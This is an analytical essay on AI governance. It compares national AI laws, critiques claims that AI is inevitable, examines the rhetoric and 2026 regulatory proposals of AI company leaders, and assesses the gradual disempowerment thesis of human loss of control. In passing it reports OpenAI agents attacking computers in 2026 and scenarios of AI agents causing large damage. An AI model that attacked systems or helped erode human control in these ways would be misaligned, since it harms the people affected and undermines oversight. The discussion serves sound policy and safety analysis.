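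Jasanoff concluded that public responses to biotechnology belong to robust and coherent political cultures. The history of abortion law since then supports her only in part. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion because its membership had changed. Public opinion was stable, with about six in ten Americans wanting abortion to be legal in all or most cases both before and after the ruling. But Americans still fought over abortion in court as a clash of rights, as one would expect from Jasanoff's account.

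AI is a new test of the idea, because Jasanoff formed it before anyone had to govern AI. Americans have taken many of their disputes about AI to court, including claims over copyright and over deaths that families blame on chatbots. Britain set up an expert institute to test models. Germany's parliament appointed a commission in 2018 with equal numbers of politicians and outside experts. All three examples fit the theory, but examples that fit are easy to pick. British courts have also heard AI copyright cases, and the American government tests models too.

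### What governments let AI do

Differences in AI law are easiest to see in the rules on facial recognition, since police forces everywhere can buy similar software. The EU's AI Act has banned some uses since February 2025, including the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build databases. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using the technology, and Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces. Police in many other parts of the country use facial recognition with few restrictions.

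Chinese rules that took effect in June 2025 bar companies from requiring a face scan to prove identity when another method would work. The rules also allow cameras in public places when public security requires them, so they restrict companies more than the police. British police scan crowds with live facial recognition, and Britain still had no law specific to it when the government opened a consultation on the subject in December 2025.

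South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, both promotes the industry and regulates it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas a company that breaks the EU's bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The low fine resembles the country's low limit on nuclear liability. It may reflect the old priority on development, or it may just be what governments do when they want an industry to grow.

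AI adoption is only loosely related to how strict a country's laws are. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act applies in both. Wealth, skills and the mix of industries probably explain more of that gap than regulation. The US Census Bureau put the American share at about 18% at the end of 2025, but it also counts smaller firms. Shortly before, the bureau had reported only about 10%, when it asked about AI used to produce goods and services rather than for any business purpose.

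Figures for individuals are also hard to compare. Microsoft estimated that about 44% of working-age people in France used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States and 16% in China. But China's official internet agency had counted 515 million users by the middle of that year, or about 37% of the population. Microsoft relies heavily on data from its own products, which people in China use less. All these numbers are a year old, and adoption has been rising quickly. They are not evidence that European law has kept Europeans from using AI, though it has stopped some uses.

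### Different publics or different institutions

If countries' laws differ because their citizens want different things, surveys should show those differences in preference. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg combined these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

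People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a difference about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, people must have picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

Americans, Britons and Germans were among those who most strongly preferred safety. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American government's approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, the least consistent with what people want, including in the United States. If public opinion determined the law, American and German rules should be much more alike than they are.

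Institutions better explain that difference. In the EU, the Commission can propose one law for the whole single market, and most companies that build the leading models are foreign. In the United States, a new federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and those companies are large domestic employers and donors. The experiment also found that people with more education, higher incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first. If politicians listen to them more than to others, policy may depart from majority opinion even in a democracy.

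Publics still differ over who should regulate AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Citizens of the two leading AI powers may see less to gain from sharing control, or they may have learned this view from their governments. The experiment did not require respondents to give anything up for safety or ask how much they cared about it, so an American who prefers safety may still vote based on food prices. It also did not measure civic epistemology, and people who all want safety may disagree about what would prove that a system is safe.

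Richter's thesis adds insiders' views from 40 interviews with experts in the United States, Germany and China in 2022 and 2023. One interviewee summed up the global debate as "Europe regulates" and "America innovates", and Richter heard the same view in other interviews and countries. But the interviews as a whole did not fit this formula neatly. Both Germans and Americans described AI as a tool, and people in all three countries talked of a race and of economic benefits. Two employees of one company gave very different accounts. One spoke in polished phrases about AI everywhere, while the other said critics treated the industry's talk of a higher purpose as a running joke.

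Richter concludes that technological capability does not predetermine AI's future, because people with competing interests struggle over it. The interviews show that this struggle exists, but they cannot show that the outcome would have been different if someone else had won. The contrasts in law are better evidence for that.

Public opinion has mattered most where an institution gave it direct power over the decision. Austria's government held a national yes-or-no vote and accepted the result. Voters in Buan were far more united than the Austrians, but their vote was unofficial and local, and South Korea continued its nuclear programme.

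### The case that technologies are discovered

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think people have much less choice than these comparisons suggest. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it decides. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

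Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that manufacturers still use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact with each other also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. If inventions depended on a particular genius or culture, such coincidences should be rare.

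Barnett and colleagues also respond to the history of nuclear power, arguing that a society can easily restrict a technology when it has a substitute that works about as well and costs little more. This fits Austria, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. They regard nuclear weapons as the proper test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They add that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners in the nineteenth century, and that the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

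The essay accepts that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but says that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. AI promises large gains at once, and in the essay's view countries that refuse it will quickly fall behind. The essay concedes that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but claims that they cannot forgo a transformative one entirely.

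### Invention, timing, scale and purpose

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what is supposed to be inevitable: that someone invents a technology, when they invent it, how widely people use it, or what they use it for.

| | Evidence that people have little choice | Evidence that they have some |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Hall and Héroult; Bell and Gray | Little, because inventions that nobody pursued leave no record |
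| Timing | OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough computing power became available | No confirmed birth of a cloned human 30 years after Dolly the sheep |
| Scale | Encryption spread despite American controls | Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the world's warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 |
| Purpose | Firms everywhere gain from cheaper labour | Police in different countries may do different things with the same cameras |

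The argument is strongest on invention, although repeated discovery proves less than it seems to. Hall and Héroult had access to the same chemistry and the same new electric generators. Their story shows that inventors move quickly once the necessary knowledge and equipment exist, but someone has to pay for these. The computing power behind GPT-4 was available because companies and governments had spent vast sums on chips over decades. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that people could have invented but did not, so they cannot show how common such cases are.

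The essay lists the wheel as an invention that separate civilisations shared. People in ancient Mexico invented it too, but they put wheels on small clay figures and did not use carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the essay's claim about invention but only partly supports its claim about scale. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that nine nuclear states are enough to destroy most cities and that none of the great powers has disarmed, but a world with nine nuclear states is still much safer than one with 25.

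Some refusals turn out to be temporary. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power. Sweden closed six of its twelve reactors and now plans to build new ones. England brought in lighter rules for gene-edited crops in 2025. Austria's refusal of nuclear power, however, has lasted 48 years. Even a refusal that eventually fails can last most of a person's working life, and it may give a government time to write rules or retrain workers. The Mechanize founders invite engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so they evidently believe people can change the timing.

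Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a criticism of the Mechanize essay, argues that people can choose to advance some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment thesis, objects that Mechanize's founders leave out agency. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks that it is becoming more so and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path. These replies show that people can influence the course of technology in principle. To refute the Mechanize argument, the critics would also need cases in which countries held back a technology that offered large and immediate profits and had no good substitute, and such cases are hard to find.

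### Why refusing AI is harder than refusing a reactor

Austria could on its own reject nuclear power because a reactor takes years to build, everyone can see it, and building one abroad does not put one in Austria. But once a developer publishes an AI model, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, and people can use many other models over the internet from servers abroad.

If a country has a 5% chance each year of abandoning a ban, the ban has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If ten countries could each develop a dangerous model, each had the same 5% yearly chance of abandoning its ban, and a single release would spread the model everywhere, the chance that all ten bans would last ten years is only about 0.6%. If an agreement with inspections cut each country's yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance would return to about 60%. These figures assume that the countries decide independently,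 but one government's decision often changes another's.

Rules on how AI is used depend much less on what other countries do. A French police force can obey the limits on live facial recognition even if the software is on sale everywhere, and a court can punish the force if it does not. Such rules will not stop criminals or people using a model at home, and they are harder to maintain when a company has foreign competitors that do not follow them. But they can govern hospitals, schools, courts and police forces, where AI will have much of its effect on people's lives.

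Training the most advanced models takes a large number of chips, which makes it more like building a reactor than copying a file. Governments therefore have a chance to intervene before a model exists to be copied, though that chance will shrink if developers learn to train equally capable models with far fewer chips.

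## How AI company leaders describe the future, and who gains authority from it

A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and governments that want to intervene depend on those companies for much of what they know about the work. The people who run these companies also publish essays about what AI will do to civilisation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two of these vanguard visions from the autumn of 2024. *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is about a thousand words of confident prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is roughly ten times as long and much more hedged. Neither man announced a product or a technical result. Barkett argues that both essays present artificial general intelligence as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable.

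### Four moves in two essays

Barkett identifies four rhetorical operations that the essays share.

| Operation | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming prophecy while prophesying | He concedes that the story will not be "entirely positive", then returns at once to the "tremendous" upside | He criticises AI leaders who sound like prophets, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan |
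| Presenting the outcome as history's course | The Intelligence Age follows the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | AI speeds humanity towards democracy, where it "was already headed" |
| Absorbing admitted risks | Jobs will change, but a lamplighter of the past would marvel at today's prosperity | Five factors limit what intelligence can achieve, but biology still advances 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 |
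| Implying that the firm is indispensable | "We" can mean humanity or the people building AI | He barely mentions Anthropic, but the cures he describes depend on the kind of AI it builds |

The charge of inevitability fits Altman's essay better than Amodei's. Altman's list of ages suggests that the next one will arrive as the earlier ones did, although he also writes that the path to it is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold their will. Amodei's remark about democracy concerns political values, not the invention of AI, and he qualifies it with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". In January 2026, however, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

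Barkett considers the objection that the disclaimers are just ordinary caution, and proposes a test. An admission of doubt is serious if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives or still matters by the end of the essay. The test is useful because anyone can apply it to any text, including those by AI's critics. Barkett concludes that Amodei's opening disclaimers fail the test. Amodei's five limiting factors do better, because he uses the time experiments take to explain why he expects progress to be about ten times faster and not a hundred.

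The study has other limits, some of which Barkett acknowledges. It covers two texts and does not measure how readers reacted, so it can show that the two leaders claim authority in their essays but not that anyone granted it. Barkett treats the similarity between two competing companies as a sign that their position in the industry, and not only personal choice, pushes leaders towards this kind of essay. But most of Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI, so the two men may write alike because they learned to think about AI in the same place. Barkett limits the claim to companies at the technical frontier that emphasise safety and are active in policy, and says that no other company fits, so the theory covers only the two cases it was developed from.

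### From a fixed outcome to a qualified manager

Essays like these can contribute to legitimation, which could work in five steps:

1. A company leader persuades people that powerful AI will arrive whatever they decide.
2. People stop debating whether anyone should build it and ask who should manage it.
3. Managing it seems to require knowledge that few people outside the companies have.
4. The companies look like the natural managers, so officials and journalists ask them to define the problem.
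5. Officials write the companies' definitions into policy, which gives the next forecast more weight.

Amodei took the second step openly in his November 2026 essay. He argued that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He also described a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He said this works better if the careful company is in the lead. A reader who accepts this has a reason to want Anthropic in front. Amodei admits that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

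In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI and politics to a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but very slow tree-like creature, to defend his forest. The comparison credits governments with wisdom and strength, but it gives the people who work closely with AI the job of telling governments when to act.

The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest. Engineers who build reactors know a great deal about them, but governments do not usually let them license their own plants. Technical knowledge is a much better reason to ask someone to testify than to let them decide. Barkett adds that a government claiming authority over a technology has to do so openly and answer to voters, whereas a company can gain authority just by describing a future that nobody can reach without that company.

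Leaders who correctly predicted rapid progress in AI have given people good reason to take their next technical forecast seriously. But their accuracy is little evidence that they should also decide who owns the technology or how much risk the public should bear.

### Belief, money or position

The leaders may simply believe what they write in these essays, or they may write what investors want to hear. Quartz said that Amodei's January essay, which reads like a threat assessment, also reads as a "positioning statement". Barkett accepts that such essays can support a company's valuation and reduce the risk of regulation, but calls this explanation incomplete. Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation also helps create a new public role, the steward of humanity's technological future, and then speaks for the interests that come with it.

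That idea is hard to test as it stands, but the three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | Leaders believe it | Investors want it | The position produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they wrote before they ran a company | Much the same | They took up the theme when they needed money | They took up the theme when they got the job |
| Private messages | They match the essays | They are more doubtful than the essays | They come to match the essays over time |
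| A forecast that starts to cost the company money | Leaders keep making it | They drop it | They keep making it if it supports their authority |
| A new chief executive with different views | The message changes | The message stays if investors like it | The newcomer soon writes a similar essay |

The public evidence suggests that Amodei believes what he says, at least about the risks. He was working on them by 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic, and many employees of rival companies have expressed similar fears in their own names. The evidence from September 2026, when he called for slower development, is mixed. A slowdown would seem to cost an AI company money, but he wrote that a coordinated one would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". He may also have been thinking of his own staff. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns just days earlier,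 according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

All three explanations could be partly right. People who expected AI to transform the world were more likely to start companies to build it, and investors who shared that expectation were more likely to fund them. The industry would then have leaders whose sincere beliefs also suit its investors. Barkett recommends studying essays by the heads of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. These would help show how far the pattern extends, though private messages that came out in lawsuits would help more.

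### What other camps gain from their stories

People other than company leaders also make forecasts that support their own authority. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) in favour of faster development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, how it portrays society, what role it gives science, and how much control it attributes to people.

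| Camp | What happens if nobody acts | Who should act | What the storytellers stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Governments, through a global "off switch" | Influence as experts on the danger |
| Andreessen | Regulation and fear cause stagnation | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Freedom and profit for investors like him |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | The communities that AI affects | A larger role for researchers who work with them |

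The last column shows different kinds of gains. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so he could make money if governments took his advice. MIRI would gain influence if governments took its warnings seriously, but its proposal would halt the most ambitious work in its own field. DAIR wants communities to help choose research questions and to be paid for taking part, which would take some authority away from professional researchers.

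Oldenburg and Papyshev describe all three camps as deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But that is a conditional forecast, like a doctor's warning that a patient will fall ill unless he stops smoking. They make a better point when they argue that each text leaves room for only one remedy. If a global off switch is the only way to survive, a government that prefers modest safety rules looks foolish, and the people who proposed the switch have no reason to compromise.

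The choice of texts probably exaggerates this effect, since people write manifestos to rally supporters and rarely discuss second-best options in them. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers. They prefer a pragmatic approach in which governments watch how AI systems perform in practice and adjust the rules. That seems sensible for harms that appear gradually, but it is riskier for harms that might be irreversible the first time they happen. This approach would also give more authority to the people who monitor the systems.

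### Critics who may help the industry

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that some criticism of AI sustains the power it attacks. In their view, AI companies and their financiers are building a network of data centres, investments and political connections, and debates about the technology act as "decoys" that distract people from it. Their five examples are debates about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, whom it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. They argue that some decoys are deliberate, but that well-meaning critics create others.

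For example, a company might invite local people to help make a system less biased. They may improve it, but they also help bring about a future that the company has presented as settled, and they have no say over who funds or owns the system. Grant funding can have a similar effect. In 2023 many academics and charities felt they had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticising it to win grants. Even the critics' applications helped make AI the subject that funders thought they should support.

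The argument is a valuable warning about attention, but Vertesi and colleagues apply it very broadly. If arguing about bias, jobs, safety or regulation can strengthen the industry, almost every criticism except their own is suspect. They offer theory and examples but don't measure whether the distraction occurs. A researcher could check whether newspapers that run more stories about AI safety run fewer about ownership, or whether governments that set up testing institutes bring fewer competition cases. People who start to worry about one of these problems may also come to worry about the others.

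Their treatment of safety is the least persuasive part. They are right that a company can use talk of danger to present itself as the only body able to prevent it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked computers in 2026 were a real problem, and somebody has to find out why they attacked, even if the research improves OpenAI's reputation. A government can investigate both the attacks and the separate question of who owns the data centres.

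In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues compare him to the railway owners who helped write laws that favoured established companies over newcomers. The comparison became more relevant in 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies asked for much stricter rules.

### The builders ask for a slower pace

By mid-July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it but differed over the role of the US government. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 people who have signed it include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

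The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world does not yet have the technical and political tools to slow everyone together.

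Amodei then called for a slower pace on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that all four of the biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

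These proposals make the inevitability claim conditional, changing "nobody can slow down" to "nobody can slow down alone". Altman's 2024 essay described a path into the next age of history, and he now wants checkpoints along it. Although Amodei now treats the pace as a choice, he still treats the arrival of very powerful AI as inevitable.

Amodei says he changed his mind because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. In 2023, when others first proposed a pause, he thought developers could have done little with the extra time, because studying the dangers of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explains why a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, but not why one became more feasible between January and September 2026. The support of rival leaders probably does more to explain that change.

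### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to VandeHei and Allen's column. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Sacks had already answered the September call by telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator. He preferred to rely on product liability, which lets people sue for the harm a product causes. He also thought that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according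 to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Some people on the left share the suspicion but want a different remedy. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sacks is right that a leader who thinks a system is too dangerous to build can stop building it without a law. Anthropic, for example, needed nobody's permission to agree to admit outside evaluators. But as Amodei noted, an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop could break antitrust law, so Sacks cannot easily recommend one while refusing any change to the law. Product liability is also weak against the largest disasters. Amodei fears that a future group of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet, which is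 more than most companies could pay. In Europe, new rules on liability for software, which apply from 9 December 2026, add to the AI Act rather than replace it.

Amodei's plan could protect established companies, depending on its details. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million, so they would hurt newcomers most. A law could avoid this by exempting small developers, as California's partly does.

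The compulsory wait could instead reduce the leading company's advantage. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and the leading company is three months, or half a generation, ahead of its nearest rival. If both had to wait three months before using each model to build the next, a generation would take nine months, and the same three-month lead would be only a third of a generation. A company that wanted a law purely to protect its lead would probably not ask for this one. It might still accept the wait if it cared more about keeping out newcomers than about staying ahead of its closest rival.

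### Who would control a slowdown

In their new story, the leaders give formal power to other people. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's models, and he warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His position passes Barkett's test because the risk he admits changes what he recommends. It also counts against the idea that leaders like him always return to the same optimistic conclusion.

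The companies could still keep a great deal of informal power. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, somebody would have to decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence and what counts as proof of a safeguard. The people best able to decide would mostly be the companies' current or former employees. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside companies to the supervisors inside some banks. But a bank supervisor answers to a public authority, while a company can usually ask an evaluator it invited in to leave. Evaluators would be much more independent if the government appointed them, paid them and let them publish bad news without the company's consent.

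Officials have only partly accepted the companies as guides. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act after the September call. Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was coldly received outside Anthropic. Still, the leaders did have some influence. Amodei noted that the White House's accord with the industry had recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies, although the resemblance does not prove that officials took the idea from him.

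Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after midterm elections in which, Stanton reported, voters showed they were unhappy about AI. If Congress passes an AI law, its definitions and exemptions will be better evidence of the companies' authority than their essays are. A law that copied its thresholds from company proposals would suggest that the leaders had helped decide what counts as dangerous, even if it restricted what they could build.

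## Whether the gradual disempowerment argument is technologically determinist

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of society even if every AI system does what its owner wants, because competition would push owners to rely on other people less and less. AI company leaders who warn about losing control usually mean that a system might disobey its makers. Jedlička calls Kulveit and colleagues' argument technologically determinist. If he is right, they have mistaken one possible path for the likely one, and societies have more ways to leave it than they suggest.

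### The steps of the argument

Jan Kulveit's February 2025 post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* restated the core of the argument, which is that institutions serve human interests mostly because people are "extremely useful" to them. A government that depends on workers' taxes and soldiers' loyalty has to keep both groups reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. The full argument combines claims about such incentives with forecasts.

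| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them | Causal | Institutions that treat people well without needing them |
| AI becomes able to replace people in nearly every role | Forecast | Important work that AI cannot learn, or that customers want people to do |
| Institutions that need people less take less care of them | Causal | Rights and benefits that survive automation |
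| Competitors displace those who keep people in charge | Causal, but worded as a forecast | Laws that bind all competitors, or human-run firms that keep up |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse | Causal | A government that repairs the damage done in the economy |
| The loss becomes global and permanent | Forecast | A large country that keeps human control and prospers |

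Researchers can already look for evidence on some of the causal claims. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of these states are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Both cases suggest that rights and benefits can continue after people's labour is no longer needed, but neither is a full test. Norway still needs its workers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them.

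The claim about culture is harder to check, because no society has ever managed without human labour and history therefore offers no direct test. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its observation that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A belief that led a whole society to stop farming would have died out with its believers. If machines did the farming, the belief could spread without destroying the economy.

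The forecast that AI could replace people in most roles looks less bold now than it did in January 2025. Progress in AI has done much less to support the forecast that people would permanently lose their influence, because that depends on what they do with whatever power they have left. The paper's overall conclusion is also more cautious than its sentence about those who resist. In *Position*, the version for a machine learning conference in July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote that the process "could lead to" an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

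### What Jedlička finds missing

Jedlička uses "determinist" partly to criticize a method. He objects to scenarios in which technical momentum determines what happens and society follows, regardless of what their authors believe about technology in general. He makes the same complaint about a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption add up until society collapses.

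One of Jedlička's objections is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same, as when companies use the profits of automation to lobby for laws that favour automation. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a room that gets too warm. Jedlička says that neither scenario includes any, so nothing in them slows the slide.

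This is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe voting and consumer choice as checks on institutions and argue that AI would weaken them. They agree with Jedlička that these checks exist but disagree about how strong they will be. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that the gradual disempowerment argument depends on institutions serving people well enough today for these checks to work. If institutions already serve many people badly, it is harder to say how much AI would take away, and preserving the existing checks would be a poor remedy.

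Jedlička also thinks the scenarios reduce people to onlookers. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He grants that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, and the machines kept spreading. But after the Swing Riots, threshing machines did not return on the old scale, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé. Jedlička thinks the workers AI threatens may organise more easily than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled professionals.

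He also expects open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the industry, and people who have lost work or independence to it. Kulveit and colleagues do mention the possibility of revolt but, as he notes, they assume that security forces equipped with AI could prevent it. History gives a reason to take that assumption seriously. The Tsar's government fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. A government that relied on drones would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

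The last omission is variation between countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss that is "global and permanent", which Jedlička thinks assumes that AI will be rolled out in much the same way everywhere. He suggests that the EU's employment protections and social security may reduce the harm from lost jobs, and that the Chinese Communist Party's power over the economy allows tighter control of how companies use AI. But these differences would not necessarily keep people in control. The Party could restrain AI companies and still give citizens little say. Variation would also help only if countries that kept people in control could compete with those that did not.

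### Why people might notice and still fail

None of the paper's six authors appears to have published a reply to Jedlička, but they had already answered some similar objections in the paper. They argue that people might see what is happening and still fail to coordinate. AI would give governments new ways to shape what citizens believe, and people would have to organise through institutions that had less reason to listen to them.

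In Kulveit's post, he says that when he argues automation could destroy people's economic power, others tend to answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says the state may stop caring, they answer that democratic culture will hold it to account, and when he doubts the culture, they go back to the economy or the state. He calls this a shell game because each answer moves the hard part of the problem somewhere else. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but a falling need for people weakens all three safeguards together.

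The chance that the economy, the state and culture all fail to protect people can depend heavily on whether their failures are linked. Suppose each has a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail in one case out of eight. If a single cause decides whether they all hold or all fail, the chance is one in two. Kulveit has a good argument that the risks are linked, though nobody knows how closely. Links between institutions can also work in people's favour. For example, a union that wins a strike can use its members and money to win an election.

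Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people steer the conversation back to more familiar dangers. He offers this as a personal impression and says he does not know the cause. His impression may be accurate, but it does not count against anyone who has engaged with the argument and still rejects it.

One commenter in the online discussion of the paper asked for a concrete story in which every step was plausible. The commenter asked why shareholders would lose the power to spend their companies' profits, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building golden statues of AI gods. The commenter thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than with none. One of the authors agreed with much of this and accepted that the paper had not spelled out how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden takeover. The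 author could still imagine serious disempowerment without a complete breakdown of the safeguards the commenter had listed, and expected them to fail first over legal rights for AI systems.

The distinction matters for whether the argument is determinist. If a few shareholders or officials keep control, they could still decide to stop, and everyone else would face a political struggle against identifiable opponents. If competition constrains the shareholders and officials too, removing one group from power would change very little.

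### When resistance would have to come

A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that, without restraint, automated organisations grow 10 percentage points a year faster than those run by people. Suppose also that resistance reduces this yearly advantage by *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*) percentage points, where *s* is the automated share of the economy and *k* measures how well people organise. The formula includes *s* because more automation gives people more to object to, and (1 − *s*) because it also leaves them with less power to act.

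| Automated share | Advantage with weak resistance (*k* = 30) | Advantage with strong resistance (*k* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 30% | 3.7 points | −0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 70% | 3.7 points | −0.5 points |
| 90% | 7.3 points | 5.5 points |

Weak resistance slows automation but never stops it. With strong resistance, the automated share rises to about 28% and stays there, because any further growth puts automated organisations at a disadvantage. But if automation passed about 72% before people organised, even strong resistance would come too late to stop it.

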